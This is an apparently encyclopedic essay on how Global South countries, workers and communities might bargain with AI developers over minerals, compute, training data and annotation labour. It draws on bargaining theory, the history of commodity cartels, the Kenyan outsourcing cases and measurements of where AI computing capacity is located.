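# Global South bargaining power over data, labor and compute in AI development

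## What AI developers buy from the Global South, and what bargaining could win

The companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) get much of what they need from abroad. Firms in the United States and China make most frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America supply minerals, text, images, data centre sites and workers who label data. Their people are also a growing share of the customers.

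Researchers and governments disagree about how much bargaining power this gives suppliers. Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms from another party because that party would be worse off without a deal. It depends on each side's outside option, which is what that side gets if the negotiation fails, such as another buyer for a country's lithium or another country for a company's labelling contract.

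### From the mine to the user

AI hardware depends on mined materials. Van de Graaf (2025), in *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race*, lists gallium and germanium for circuitry, silicon for chips, rare earths for cooling fans and copper for cables. The batteries in users' phones and laptops also need lithium and cobalt. The Democratic Republic of Congo is the main source of mined cobalt, and Argentina and Chile are among the largest producers of lithium. AI developers seldom buy any of these materials directly. Mining companies, many of them foreign, sell to refiners, who sell to component makers. Governments of producing countries decide who may mine and export, but China also has control over supply because it refines more than 90 percent of the world's gallium and rare earths, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). AI accounts for only a small share of demand for most of these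 metals, which comes mainly from electric vehicles and power grids, so a government that restricts cobalt exports is bargaining mainly with battery makers.

Compute consists of chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train leading models, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes nearly all of them. Cloud companies and AI developers are the main buyers, while most Global South countries place only small orders. The US government can also block sales through export controls, as it has done with advanced chips for China.

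A data centre needs land, power, water and a permit from its host country. Companies such as Microsoft and Google choose among the countries offering these, and a government can refuse to host one. Some hosts have a lot to offer. Brazil, for example, gets 88 percent of its electricity from renewable sources, according to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026), although data centres there already compete with farms for water.

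The next input is text. Developers train a language model to predict passages from an enormous collection of writing, much of it copied from the web. Often no one sells them this material, because people wrote it for other reasons and the developer decides what to collect. Negotiation becomes possible when a ministry, hospital or language community holds material that is not on the open web, or when a state imposes data localization, a legal duty to store or process certain data inside the country or to keep a copy there. Places with few people online produce little text to collect, so models fit them badly. *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, 2024) describes the same problem with images. Tanzania's government wanted software to help it set priorities for road repairs, but the existing algorithms had been trained on smooth American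 and European roads, so researchers had to label a Tanzanian dataset by hand and train a new algorithm from scratch.

Annotation is human work that labels, ranks, corrects or writes examples used to train or test AI systems. Some annotators find tasks on online platforms, which treat them as independent contractors. Others work for outsourcing firms, which employ them on behalf of a developer or platform. These firms often also do content moderation, which means reviewing posts for a social media platform, and the moderators' decisions become training data for automatic filters. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) found 17 major outsourcing firms operating across 43 of Africa's 55 countries, mostly for North American and European clients. The client usually defines the work, while the outsourcing firm signs the employment contracts. *The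 dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (Tubaro, 2025) argues that this arrangement lets AI producers profit from the labour without taking responsibility for wages or supervision.

A model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant, so developers collect several answers to the same question and ask people which is better. These judgements are called preference data, and training on them makes the model more likely to give the kind of answers people preferred. This is one common method of alignment, which means making an AI system act on intended goals and values. An annotator in Kenya may supply the judgement, but the developer defines "better" in its guidelines and can also have another AI model do some of the judging.

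Before release, the developer tests the model. Some of this testing is red teaming, in which workers, some of them outsourced, try to provoke harmful answers. Governments may also test the model through a safety institute, a public body that examines advanced AI systems and studies their risks. The developer generally decides whether to release the model, whom to build for and how to make money from the product.

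Finally, the company sells access, or gives it away and earns from it in other ways, and sets the price and conditions of use. A customer who dislikes these terms may be able to switch to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, if they have the machines to run it. Complaints are harder to pursue. Anthony and colleagues point out that multinational companies' regional offices mostly handle sales and local operations, while the staff responsible for policy and trustworthy AI tend to work at headquarters, often in the United States.

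### Which countries the Global South includes

The Global South usually means the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. There is no official list, and writers on AI draw the boundary differently. Anthony and colleagues count both China and India as Global South countries. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, prefer "Global Majority" for countries that have experienced economic marginalization and whose communities have been racialized as minorities. They treat China as an exception to the general shortage of AI resources. Anthony and colleagues use "Global Majority" for people rather than countries, including marginalized groups in rich countries. Brookings discusses two rich Gulf states, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, alongside India and Brazil.

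Which countries count as part of the Global South matters because they have very different alternatives if a negotiation fails. China has its own frontier AI developers. It also dominates several stages of mineral refining, so when the United States restricted chip sales, China could answer with curbs on gallium and germanium. India cannot match that leverage, but it has a market of more than a billion people, several home-grown language models, and a publicly funded pool of about 18,000 graphics processors (the chips that do most AI computation), for which the government sets the price and conditions of access. The Gulf states have money and energy. Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund has allocated more than $40 billion to AI investments, and OpenAI and its partners are planning a 5-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi.

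Kenya mainly sells AI developers the labour of educated young people, which India, the Philippines and Uganda can also offer. Congo's position is stronger in one respect, since no other country mines nearly as much cobalt. But the IEA reports that batteries without cobalt are spreading quickly, so buyers who can wait can switch to those. Evidence that China or Abu Dhabi got a good deal is a poor guide to what Kenya or Congo could get.

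### Terms, rules and values

Bargaining could win better terms, such as higher pay for annotators, safer work, a larger share of mining revenue, cheaper access to chips, or a refinery built near the mine. It could also win influence over the laws, standards and international bodies that govern AI. By Brookings' count, less than a tenth of AI governance frameworks originate in the Global South. Companies and governments outside Europe also adopt the standards in European law, and development agencies and AI summits strongly influence African policy, according to Just Tech, a programme of the US Social Science Research Council.

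The remaining aim concerns values, or how models behave. Developers cannot avoid moral choices, even when building a narrow tool. Anthony and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether a patient has tuberculosis. Its developers have to decide whether a false alarm is worse than a missed infection, and a clinic in a country with few doctors might weigh the two differently from an engineer in California. Chatbot developers also have to make choices about religion, family, politics and what counts as a polite refusal.

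Achieving one aim may not achieve another. An outsourcing firm could double its annotators' pay without changing the guidelines they follow. A government could win a seat on a United Nations panel without gaining any royalties. A developer could commission surveys in Kenya and make its chatbot answer as most Kenyans would want, but still leave Kenyan institutions with no power to object when the next version behaves differently.

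### Governments, workers and communities

Several parties within a country bargain, and they want different things. Governments want investment, tax revenue and jobs, and sometimes prestige. Workers want pay, security and protection from harm. Communities near a mine or data centre care about water, land and a share of the proceeds. Communities that hold a language or traditional knowledge may want to keep it out of the market altogether.

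A government and its workers can want very different things, as they did in Kenya. Former moderators of Facebook posts sued both Sama, the outsourcing firm that employed them in Nairobi, and Meta, its client. They alleged human rights violations at a facility where pay was as little as $1.50 an hour; both companies deny wrongdoing. In December 2024 President William Ruto sided with the employers. Perrigo (2024), in *Kenya's President Wades Into Meta Lawsuits*, reports that Ruto said Sama had thought of moving to Uganda and promised outsourcing firms that, under a changed law, "nobody will take you to court again on any matter." The bill's text instead shielded the firms' clients, such as Meta or OpenAI, from lawsuits against their contractors. Its drafter, the Senate majority leader, said that the industry had asked for the change and that unemployed young people would benefit.

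By July 2026 the bill was before the National Assembly, where majority leader Kimani Ichung'wah presented it as a gain for workers. He told lawmakers that clause 10 would recognise remote workers, including those in outsourcing, as employees (allAfrica, *Kenya*, 2026). *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* (Kipruto, 2026) reports that labour leaders read that clause and the next two as protection for multinational technology firms. Both readings may be correct, because a worker can legally become an employee of the outsourcing firm and lose any claim against the company that designed the work. Around the same time, the Cabinet adopted an outsourcing policy and created a standing committee on AI (Whitehead, *Kenya's Cabinet forms AI committee, adopts outsourcing policy*, 2026).

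Even governments that are neither corrupt nor indifferent may act this way. Anthony and colleagues observe that a state may fear that protecting its public from harmful practices will drive away investment that livelihoods depend on. Governments face the same dilemma over mining. Argentina and Madagascar both court foreign mining companies, and people near the mines bear much of the harm. Tubaro cites a count of 28 social conflicts around mining in Argentina in 2022, and evidence of harm to communities around Ambatovy, a large nickel and cobalt mine in Madagascar jointly owned by a Japanese and a South Korean company.

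Interests also differ among workers. Many Argentine annotators are graduates who have a main job elsewhere and do platform tasks for extra income in dollars. In Madagascar, annotation is more often a first job, at a small local company that works for French clients. Many of the younger workers there still live with their parents because the pay does not cover the cost of living in the capital. An Argentine with a salary can turn down a badly paid task more easily than a Madagascan graduate with no other offer.

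### Exploitation, opportunity or unused leverage

Critics of the present arrangement often describe it as a continuation of colonialism. In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias use the term "data colonialism" for the appropriation of human life as data, which they compare to the way colonial powers treated land and resources as free for the taking. Abeba Birhane's *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) argues that Western companies bring systems built for other societies to Africa, present them as solutions to African problems, and gain control of infrastructure while local products fail to develop. *Decolonial AI* (2020), by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, extends the criticism to low-paid annotation and the testing of new systems on populations with weak legal protection. Posada's *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (2026) draws on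 interviews with 38 data workers, most of them in Venezuela, and argues that AI platforms depend on existing inequality.

The analogy is limited because annotators apply for their jobs, and Tubaro finds no evidence so far of forced labour in data work. The critics base their case instead on who gains and who had alternatives, and Tubaro's two cases support them on this. Other employers or workers' families cover costs that the pay does not, and neither country has used its place in the chain to move into better-paid stages.

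Defenders of outsourcing and foreign investment compare this work with what an unemployed graduate in Nairobi or Antananarivo would otherwise be doing. Digital work can bring foreign currency and a first formal job, and India and the Philippines are the models Ruto had in mind. Brookings also hopes that countries can "leapfrog" older systems by combining AI with renewable power and public digital infrastructure. Mercy Mutemi, the lawyer who leads the Kenyan cases, accepts the need for jobs but denies that they require exploitation. She and the Kenyan government disagree partly about facts, namely whether employers would leave if the law made clients liable and how many jobs would be lost if they did.

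Others think both camps underrate the suppliers, who have leverage they aren't using. Danish (2026), in *AI and the Global South*, written for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organization of developing countries, names large youth populations and vast data resources as two assets these countries could use. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Critical Minerals Workshop Summary Report* describes mineral producers as "actors with voices in governance processes" as well as sites of extraction. Lugonzo (2026), in *New Leverage, Old Risks*, argues more cautiously that export controls can turn ore into bargaining power and local industry, but that without varied buyers and sound institutions the gains may be fragile or go to a small elite.

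An asset gives a country leverage only if the buyer would find it hard to do without. A large young population gives little leverage when neighbouring countries have one too. Whether data gives leverage depends on which data it is and who else holds a copy.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

No single method can settle whether suppliers are able to improve their position, or which of the three aims they can reach.

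- Bargaining theory works out what a supplier could win under stated assumptions. Whether a real country meets the assumptions is a separate question.
- Statistics on production, trade and computing capacity show who depends on whom. They are weakest on annotation, because official classifications do not define AI or data work well enough to measure the flow between countries.
- Export restrictions show how buyers react when a government actually withholds something, although prices and technology change at the same time.
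- Laws and trade agreements record what a state may demand. They do not reveal whether anyone enforces it.
- Reports of particular negotiations, over health records or a data centre for example, can show who gave way and why. Deals that ended quietly rarely leave such reports.
- Surveys and interviews describe pay and conditions, with results that depend on who answers. Pidoux and colleagues had 81 responses, and five of the eight authors belong to the moderators' union. Cunyan Ma, who built a map of data workers and their clients, says in Brown University's *Brown student maps the hidden global labor powering AI* (2026) that most knowledge of these workers comes from anecdotal reports. A randomized trial can isolate the effect of one change in their conditions, at least for the people who took part.
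- Court records contain claims, defences and rulings. A ruling that a case may proceed does not establish that the claims are true.
- Experiments on models measure whose opinions their answers resemble. They cannot tell whether a closer match came from bargaining or from a developer's own commercial choice.
- Membership lists and votes show who was in the room when governments discussed the rules. Influence is harder to see, and requires evidence that a text or a decision changed.

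## Bargaining theory: when a supplier can set terms

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) sets out a standard economic model of how two parties divide the gains from a deal. Nash meant it to cover cases such as trade between two states and talks between an employer and a union. He assumed that both sides are rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully aware of what the other wants. He required their agreement to leave no joint gain unclaimed, to treat identical parties identically, and to stay the same if options they had rejected were removed. The only agreement that meets these requirements is the one that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. If the two sides can pay each other money, each gains the same amount.

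### Splitting the surplus

Suppose an annotation contract is worth 100 in total. If talks fail, the buyer can hire someone else and keep 80, while the supplier can find other work worth 5. These outside options add up to 85, so a deal creates a surplus of 15. Each side gets its outside option plus half the surplus, so the supplier gets 5 + 7.5 = 12.5 and the buyer gets 80 + 7.5 = 87.5.

Now suppose that rival suppliers agree not to undercut one another, so that the buyer's best alternative is worth only 40. The surplus grows to 55 and the supplier gets 5 + 27.5 = 32.5. The supplier does the same work as before and earns more only because the buyer's alternative is worse. In general, if the contract is worth V, the buyer's outside option is b and the supplier's is s, the supplier gets ½(V + s − b). The supplier therefore gains half a unit for each unit that b falls.

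Some economists think this is the wrong way to use outside options. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys models in which the two sides take turns making offers and lose something by waiting. In these models, an outside option matters only if it is better than what a party would get by continuing to bargain. Two equally patient sides would divide the 100 evenly. A buyer who can get 80 elsewhere will not accept 50, so the supplier concedes 80 and keeps 20. If the buyer can get only 40 elsewhere, it would do worse by leaving, so the supplier gets 50.

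| Situation | Buyer's option | Supplier's option | Supplier gets (equal split of surplus) | Supplier gets (alternating offers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers compete | 80 | 5 | 12.5 | 20 |
| Suppliers act together | 40 | 5 | 32.5 | 50 |
| Suppliers compete, but this one finds better work elsewhere | 80 | 15 | 17.5 | 20 |
| Suppliers compete, and refusal brings a tariff costing 20 | 80 | −15 | 2.5 | 20 |

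*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the two predictions, and the alternating-offers model did well against the conventional one. Which model is appropriate depends on why the parties want to settle, a distinction that *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) draws. If they mainly fear that talks will collapse for good, Nash's calculation should start from their outside options. If they mainly want to avoid delay, it should start from how each side fares while talks continue, for example with a mine standing idle or a product launch slipping.

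In both models the supplier gains a lot when its rivals stop competing. The models differ on modest improvements to the supplier's own position. If a government finds a slightly better alternative buyer for its ore, it gains something under an equal split, but under alternating offers it gains only if that buyer would pay more than the current one was already going to pay.

Nash assumed that neither side could harm the other without its consent, so he left out threats like the tariff in the last row, which governments can make. An article in Bot Populi, an online publication on digital policy and the Global South, describes how the US government used tariffs to get India to negotiate and opened a trade-law case against Brazil. Under an equal split, such a threat can eliminate most of a supplier's gain before anyone carries it out.

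### Four conditions for leverage

A supplier has leverage when the buyer has few substitutes, such as another country, another material or a machine. AI models that can judge answers are a substitute for some annotators, so they strengthen the buyer's position even if no other country offers cheaper labour.

Replacing the supplier also has to be slow. A buyer that needs five years to open a new mine has a poor outside option during that time and perhaps a good one afterward. If the supplier demands a high price, buyers have a reason to start digging elsewhere sooner.

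The supplier must be able to withstand the losses from refusing. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein conclude that "it always pays to be more patient." In the simplest version of their model, with offers following each other quickly, the supplier's share equals the buyer's rate of impatience divided by the sum of both rates. A supplier that loses value from delay three times as fast as the buyer therefore gets a quarter of what they are dividing. A worker with rent due next week and a finance ministry that depends on mining royalties are both impatient in this sense, while a buyer with a large stockpile can wait.

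Finally, the negotiator must control the resource. A mining ministry can, at least in theory, stop ore exports. A union can withhold labour only if its members stop working, and nobody can withdraw web pages that developers have already copied. A supplier without this control may be unable to set terms even if it meets the other conditions. For example, a language community may own the only good recordings of its language, which have no substitute, and still have no leverage once someone has put a copy online.

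### Why supplier coalitions break

Suppliers can most easily worsen the buyer's alternatives by agreeing on a price, but each can gain by breaking the agreement. Suppose two countries share the contract from the example, so that each gets 16.25 of the 32.5. Either could offer to do all the work for 25. The buyer would then keep 75 instead of 67.5, and that country would earn 25 instead of 16.25. Each country has this incentive and knows that the other does too. If both keep undercutting, the price falls towards the 5 that each could earn elsewhere.

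Countries that expect to keep selling together for years have a reason not to cheat, because cheating now costs them shared profits later. Theory cannot determine whether this reason will outweigh the temptation to cheat, as Levenstein and Suslow (2006) point out in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, so they reviewed studies of actual cartels, mostly among firms. The average cartel lasted about five years, but there were two clusters, one of short-lived cartels and one of long-lived ones. Cheating broke up some cartels, but new producers entering the market and the difficulty of renegotiating shares when conditions changed were bigger problems. The cartels that survived tended to have flexible organizations and ways of monitoring their members and keeping newcomers out.

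Commodity-producing countries have had similar trouble. Baffes, Nagle and Streifel (2025), in *International Commodity Agreements and Cartels*, trace a century of attempts to keep prices high or stable by managing supply. Britain restricted rubber exports from its Asian colonies between 1922 and 1928, and according to the World Bank the higher prices encouraged production elsewhere. The International Tin Council collapsed in 1985 when it could no longer support the price.

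Copper looked more promising. Chile, Peru, Zambia and Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo) formed an exporters' council in 1967. Together with four countries that joined later, they had about 30 percent of world refinery output and half of known reserves, according to *Climate policy and cartelization risk for critical minerals* (2025). The council tried to cut production in 1974, but The National (2023) reports that it missed its goals for both output and price. Its members struggled to coordinate, and when prices rise, copper users cut their purchases more readily than oil users do. The council dissolved in 1988.

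The International Bauxite Association, founded in 1974, did better for a while. The price of bauxite, the ore of aluminium, had tripled by 1979. But a coalition that depends on one large member has to make that member better off staying than leaving, and Australia, which mined about 40 percent of the world's supply, saw no benefit in staying. Australia left, and the association fell apart.

OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, has outlasted all of these. Its members hold a large share of a product that users cannot quickly replace. A copper cartel formed in 1918 succeeded by taking on a limited task. It used export quotas to sell off surplus metal from the First World War and disbanded in 1924 once it had finished.

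Annotation has few of the features that held OPEC together. Any country with educated people and decent internet access can enter the market, and no government can monitor what thousands of platform workers accept for a task. If Kenya, Uganda and the Philippines agreed on a minimum price, clients could move the work to India or Madagascar. A coalition of workers with a scarce skill, such as doctors who label scans or fluent writers of a little-used language, would be easier to hold together because fewer people could replace them.

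### Who is stuck after the money is spent

Bargaining power can also shift during a project. Raymond Vernon, who studied multinational companies, called this the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a company builds a mine, it can choose among countries, so governments compete by offering tax breaks. Once the company has invested in the mine, it cannot move it, so the government can ask for better terms.

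A data centre might cost 60 to build and bring in 100. The company expects a profit of 40 in the host country, or 35 in the country next door. Before construction, the two sides are bargaining over the difference of 5, so an equal split gives the host 2.5. After construction, the company might recover only 10 by abandoning the site. The two sides would then be bargaining over 90, and an equal split would give the host 45. The company would be left with 55, less than it spent. A company that foresees this will stay away, or insist on a contract that lets it take the government to international arbitration. A host with a reputation for rewriting deals may therefore get worse terms at the start.

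It is uncertain how far this applies to data centres. Land, buildings and power lines stay where they are, but chips become outdated within a few years, and the host usually needs both the company and the US government to get replacements. A company unhappy with new terms can stop upgrading the site and put its next generation of chips elsewhere.

In annotation, by contrast, bargaining power tends to shift toward the client. The client sends files to people with laptops and has little invested in any one city. It may have spent a few weeks explaining its guidelines, but it owns the finished labels and can show them to the next firm. The workers and their government have invested more, in degrees, training programmes, office leases and sometimes a move to the capital. Their position weakens as they come to depend on the work. Sama's moderators, for example, had little to withhold when the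 firm lost its contract with Meta. The client is vulnerable mainly in the middle of an urgent project, when a few weeks' delay would cost it more than higher pay.

### Unequal dependence between countries

Political scientists have applied much the same logic to whole economies. Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) examined how Nazi Germany built up trade with smaller countries in southeastern Europe. Germany bought a large share of their exports, but each country made up only a small share of German trade. Ending this trade would have hurt them far more than Germany, relative to their size, and this gave Germany influence over them.

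Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished sensitivity from vulnerability in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). A country is sensitive to a disruption if it suffers before it has time to adjust, and vulnerable if it still suffers after trying the alternatives. Battery makers that can switch to cobalt-free designs are sensitive to a sudden stop in cobalt exports but not very vulnerable, so the exporter's leverage is temporary.

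Both books are mainly about how much each side depends on the other. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that the shape of the network also matters. Money, data and components often flow through a few hubs. A state with jurisdiction over a hub can monitor what passes through it or cut others off, provided it has the laws and agencies to do so. In 2012, under pressure from Western governments, SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, disconnected Iranian banks.

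In AI, the main hubs are American chip designers, American cloud companies and Chinese mineral refineries. If Congo's cobalt goes to those refineries, China is better placed than Congo to deny it to a particular manufacturer. Open-weight models remove one hub, since nobody can switch off a model that a ministry has already downloaded.

Ordinary users are suppliers too, because technology companies depend on their data. In 2021, Nicholas Vincent and colleagues proposed the term "data leverage" for the power this gives users over those companies. They described three ways to use it: people can hold a data strike by deleting their data or no longer producing it, poison the company's data by feeding it misleading material, or give their data to a competitor.

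Data leverage works poorly for small groups. A model trained on billions of pages barely changes when a thousand people withdraw their pages, and a data strike doesn't remove text the developer has already stored. Leverage should work better for data that is rare and keeps needing renewal, such as current hospital records or speech in a language with few recordings. Bot Populi calls data non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for others. A hospital should therefore settle terms before handing over a copy of its records, because it can't credibly threaten to withhold the same records later. Bot Populi also calls data non-excludable, meaning that nobody can stop others from using it, but that is too strong for records on a hospital's own servers.

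### From a better price to a say in the rules

In the worked example, the supplier earns more but gains no say in the annotation guidelines. Nash's model gives a reason to expect this. When the parties can pay each other, they do best by choosing the arrangement with the largest total value and using money to divide that value. They include a rule in the deal only if it is worth more to the supplier than it costs the buyer.

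Suppose a Kenyan agency wants the right to veto a developer's guidelines. The veto is worth 10 to the agency and would cost the developer 30 in delay and lost control. Both would prefer that the developer pay the agency an extra 15 instead, which leaves the agency 5 better off than the veto would and saves the developer 15. If the agency asked only to see the guidelines, and this cost the developer 4, the two would write that right into the contract as long as the agency valued it at more than 4. So a supplier bargaining over money tends to win the rules that cost the buyer least.

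Poverty makes this worse, since a government short of revenue will value cash highly. A country bargaining alone also has reason to take money instead of a good rule, because the rule may benefit many other countries. Kenya would keep all of a payment, but if it won a safety requirement for a model used worldwide, most of the benefit would go to people elsewhere.

Some suppliers will not sell for money alone. A community may refuse to license its sacred texts at any price unless it controls how they are used. Others can use issue linkage, making agreement on one subject depend on agreement on another. A government could allow a data centre only if its operator reports large training runs, or withhold its vote for a trade text until other states accept a rule on AI. Linkage works if the government controls what it is offering, the other side cannot easily get it elsewhere, and the government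 would really refuse a deal that lacked its condition, even for a larger payment.

Richer countries also use linkage, and often have more to link. A supplier that keeps a digital tax or a data law can face the same US tariffs that weaken its outside option. If it gains leverage in one market, it may have to use that leverage to defend rules it already has.

### Southern governments and catastrophic AI risk

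In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) make the most developed argument that supplying countries could shape rules. They are concerned with AI that pursues goals at odds with human values and could cause serious harm worldwide. Most researchers who study how to govern this risk focus on the United States, China and Europe. Abungu, Malonza and Adan argue that other countries, such as India, Brazil and Singapore (a rich country they count as part of the Global South), could matter more than these researchers assume.

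Abungu and colleagues begin with computing power. India already had government supercomputers in 2023, and Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data centre capacity there. Abungu and colleagues want host governments to require reports of large training runs, inspect data centres at random and make operators check who their customers are. They accept that American regulation would probably remain the main control over American companies. A company that dislikes the inspections can also train its models at home; OpenAI trained GPT-4 in Iowa.

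Still, this proposal turns leverage into governance more directly than the others, because the condition attached to the site is itself a rule. That condition would have the most force after construction, when moving is expensive.

Abungu and colleagues' proposal for annotation is weaker. Governments would raise minimum wages, require psychological support and increase taxes on outsourcing firms. These measures would make training on human preferences more expensive, and so make very capable AI harder to build. Abungu and colleagues concede that leading companies may be able to afford the higher costs, in which case the measures might do little for safety. Workers would still benefit if the jobs stayed, but developers would be paying more without accepting any rule. Clients could also move the work to a country without the tax or use AI feedback instead. Training on human preferences is also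 one of the main ways developers make models safer, so taxing it might discourage safety work.

Another lever concerns open-weight models, which developers in India or Singapore could modify to make more dangerous. Abungu and colleagues suggest that governments require risk assessments, and approval before release when the risk is severe. Here a country matters because it can cause or prevent harm, even if it sells nothing. Enforcement would require a well-funded regulator, which they admit many of these countries lack.

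The rest of their case is historical. At the Paris climate conference in 2015, India insisted that rich countries take on heavier duties because they had caused most of the problem, and the final agreement says developed countries should take the lead in cutting emissions. In 2001 an African-led group of states, supported by Brazil and India, among others, secured a World Trade Organization (WTO) declaration on patents and public health. It confirmed that governments could license local firms to make patented medicines without the patent owner's consent. A 2003 decision let countries without drug factories import the copies.

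These changes to rules are better evidence than speeches, but in both cases the countries had leverage beyond their arguments. India was the world's third-largest emitter, so an agreement without it would have been much less useful. Some of the states that wanted cheaper medicines could make them, and existing law gave them some room to do so. It is harder to identify similar leverage for a country with no frontier developer and no large data centre, because the United States and China could agree on limits for their own companies without consulting it.

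Global South governments with more influence would not necessarily use it to argue for caution. Abungu and colleagues warn that these governments may come to see very capable AI as essential to development and so press for lighter international rules, lax privacy enforcement and cheap annotation.

### Bargaining through BRICS

BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Its members regulate AI in different ways and do not want a common rulebook. *Who Writes AI’s Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?* (2026), from the South African Institute of International Affairs, argues that they should bargain together instead. It urges the group to fund shared computing facilities through its New Development Bank and to negotiate collective access to chips. Its underlying claim is that only those who own what AI systems need will write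 the rules.

A BRICS compute partnership would be mainly a coalition of buyers. A group that places one big order can expect a better price than its members would get separately, and a shared facility would give smaller members an alternative when a cloud company raises its prices. China's membership would cause difficulties. Given its export controls, the US government would have particular reason to block a joint chip order that included China. China also has chips and models of its own to sell, so its interests differ from those of members that only buy. India and Brazil might do better with a smaller group, though they would then lose the combined buying power that makes BRICS attractive.

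In *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) doubt that a united bloc will form soon. The countries differ too much in capability, with India and Fiji at opposite ends. Some rely on American cloud services, others rely on Chinese equipment and open models, and others model their regulations on Europe's, so a concession that helps one country may not help another. They also want different things from AI policy, from rapid development to national control.

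At a recent WTO ministerial conference, the United States asked for a permanent ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, which include software and other digital products. According to Bot Populi, Brazil was the only prominent digital economy in the Global South to resist. India accepted a four-year pause, while China remained in a separate arrangement that rules out such duties until a review after five years. Three leading BRICS members therefore took different positions on an issue where they might have been expected to cooperate.

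Cai and Guan expect looser coordination on particular issues, such as affordable computing power, open models and data in local languages. Governments would choose a forum to suit each issue, perhaps the G20 for computing costs and UNESCO for ethics. This would require less of them than a bloc, but they could attend more meetings and still have little influence, which critics call the paradox of participation. India, Brazil and South Africa have already issued a joint statement on AI and data through the G20, though such a statement does not stop a signatory from accepting a better private offer. Cai and Guan acknowledge that most such coordination has so far produced only declarations and working groups, not shared funding or joint procurement.

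## Measurements of dependence: compute, minerals and language data

Statistics can help show whether a supplier country meets the conditions for leverage, but the result depends on whether one counts what its companies supply or what is produced on its territory. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements, from helium to data centre capacity, and record separately where each element's suppliers are headquartered and where production takes place. Swiss companies supply nine elements, but Switzerland hosts production of only one. Vietnam hosts four, including chip assembly and testing, but its own companies supply only one. Neither measure shows that the government controls the activity.

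### Computing capacity

In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) made the first world map of the AI computing that cloud companies rent to the public. They counted computing by its location because a state can inspect or restrict a data centre on its own territory much more easily than one abroad. In October 2023 they searched the websites and customer interfaces of three American companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). They listed every cloud region (a cluster of linked data centres in one area) and the Nvidia chips customers could rent there.

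Only 39 countries and territories had a cloud region, and 30 had one with AI chips. China had 27 regions with such chips, the United States had 22, and the rest of the world had 52. Lehdonvirta and colleagues use "Compute North" for countries whose chips are good enough to develop models, "Compute South" for those whose chips are more useful for running finished ones, and "compute deserts" for those that host no public cloud AI computing.

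South Africa was the only African country on the list, and its one region with AI chips offered only the V100, which Nvidia launched in 2017. The five Latin American countries with AI chips also had nothing newer than the V100. India had one region with the A100, launched in 2020. Customers could rent the H100, then the most powerful chip, only in the United States and the Netherlands.

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu's follow-up survey, *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), covered nine cloud companies with about 70 percent of the global market. It added data on which countries' companies own the data centres and which supply the chips. The New York Times, which published some of the results in June 2025, reported that American companies ran 87 AI computing hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. A government may therefore have a data centre on its territory and still depend on foreign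 companies to operate it and supply its chips.

A count of cloud regions treats a region with a hundred chips the same as one with a hundred thousand, so China appears to be ahead of the United States. The 2023 census also left out Google's own AI chips, government supercomputers, and private clusters like those Meta used to train its early Llama models. The United Arab Emirates had three cloud regions and no AI chips in the census, but it now plans to build one of the world's largest AI campuses. Cloud companies keep chip numbers secret, and none of the ten experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed would or could supply any. However, the experts generally agreed that American regions probably had more of any given chip than regions elsewhere.

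Epoch AI, a research organization, keeps a dataset of large AI clusters. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in it, and China had 15 percent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the dataset, estimates that it covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world total and cautions that a cluster's location does not show who uses it, because customers can rent many clusters remotely. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds, since they include only verified systems and China reveals little about its computing infrastructure.

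Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, gives a newer estimate based on customs records of chip shipments and the chips that countries make for themselves. It estimates that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, leaving about 18 percent for the rest of the world, including Europe, Japan and the Gulf states.

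Smuggling makes customs records less reliable. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, and its median estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's computing power. Counting Malaysia's chips from its import records would therefore include chips that are now in China.

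Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Most frontier developers rent their chips, so these five companies supply other AI companies as well as foreign governments. China is not yet much of an alternative, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

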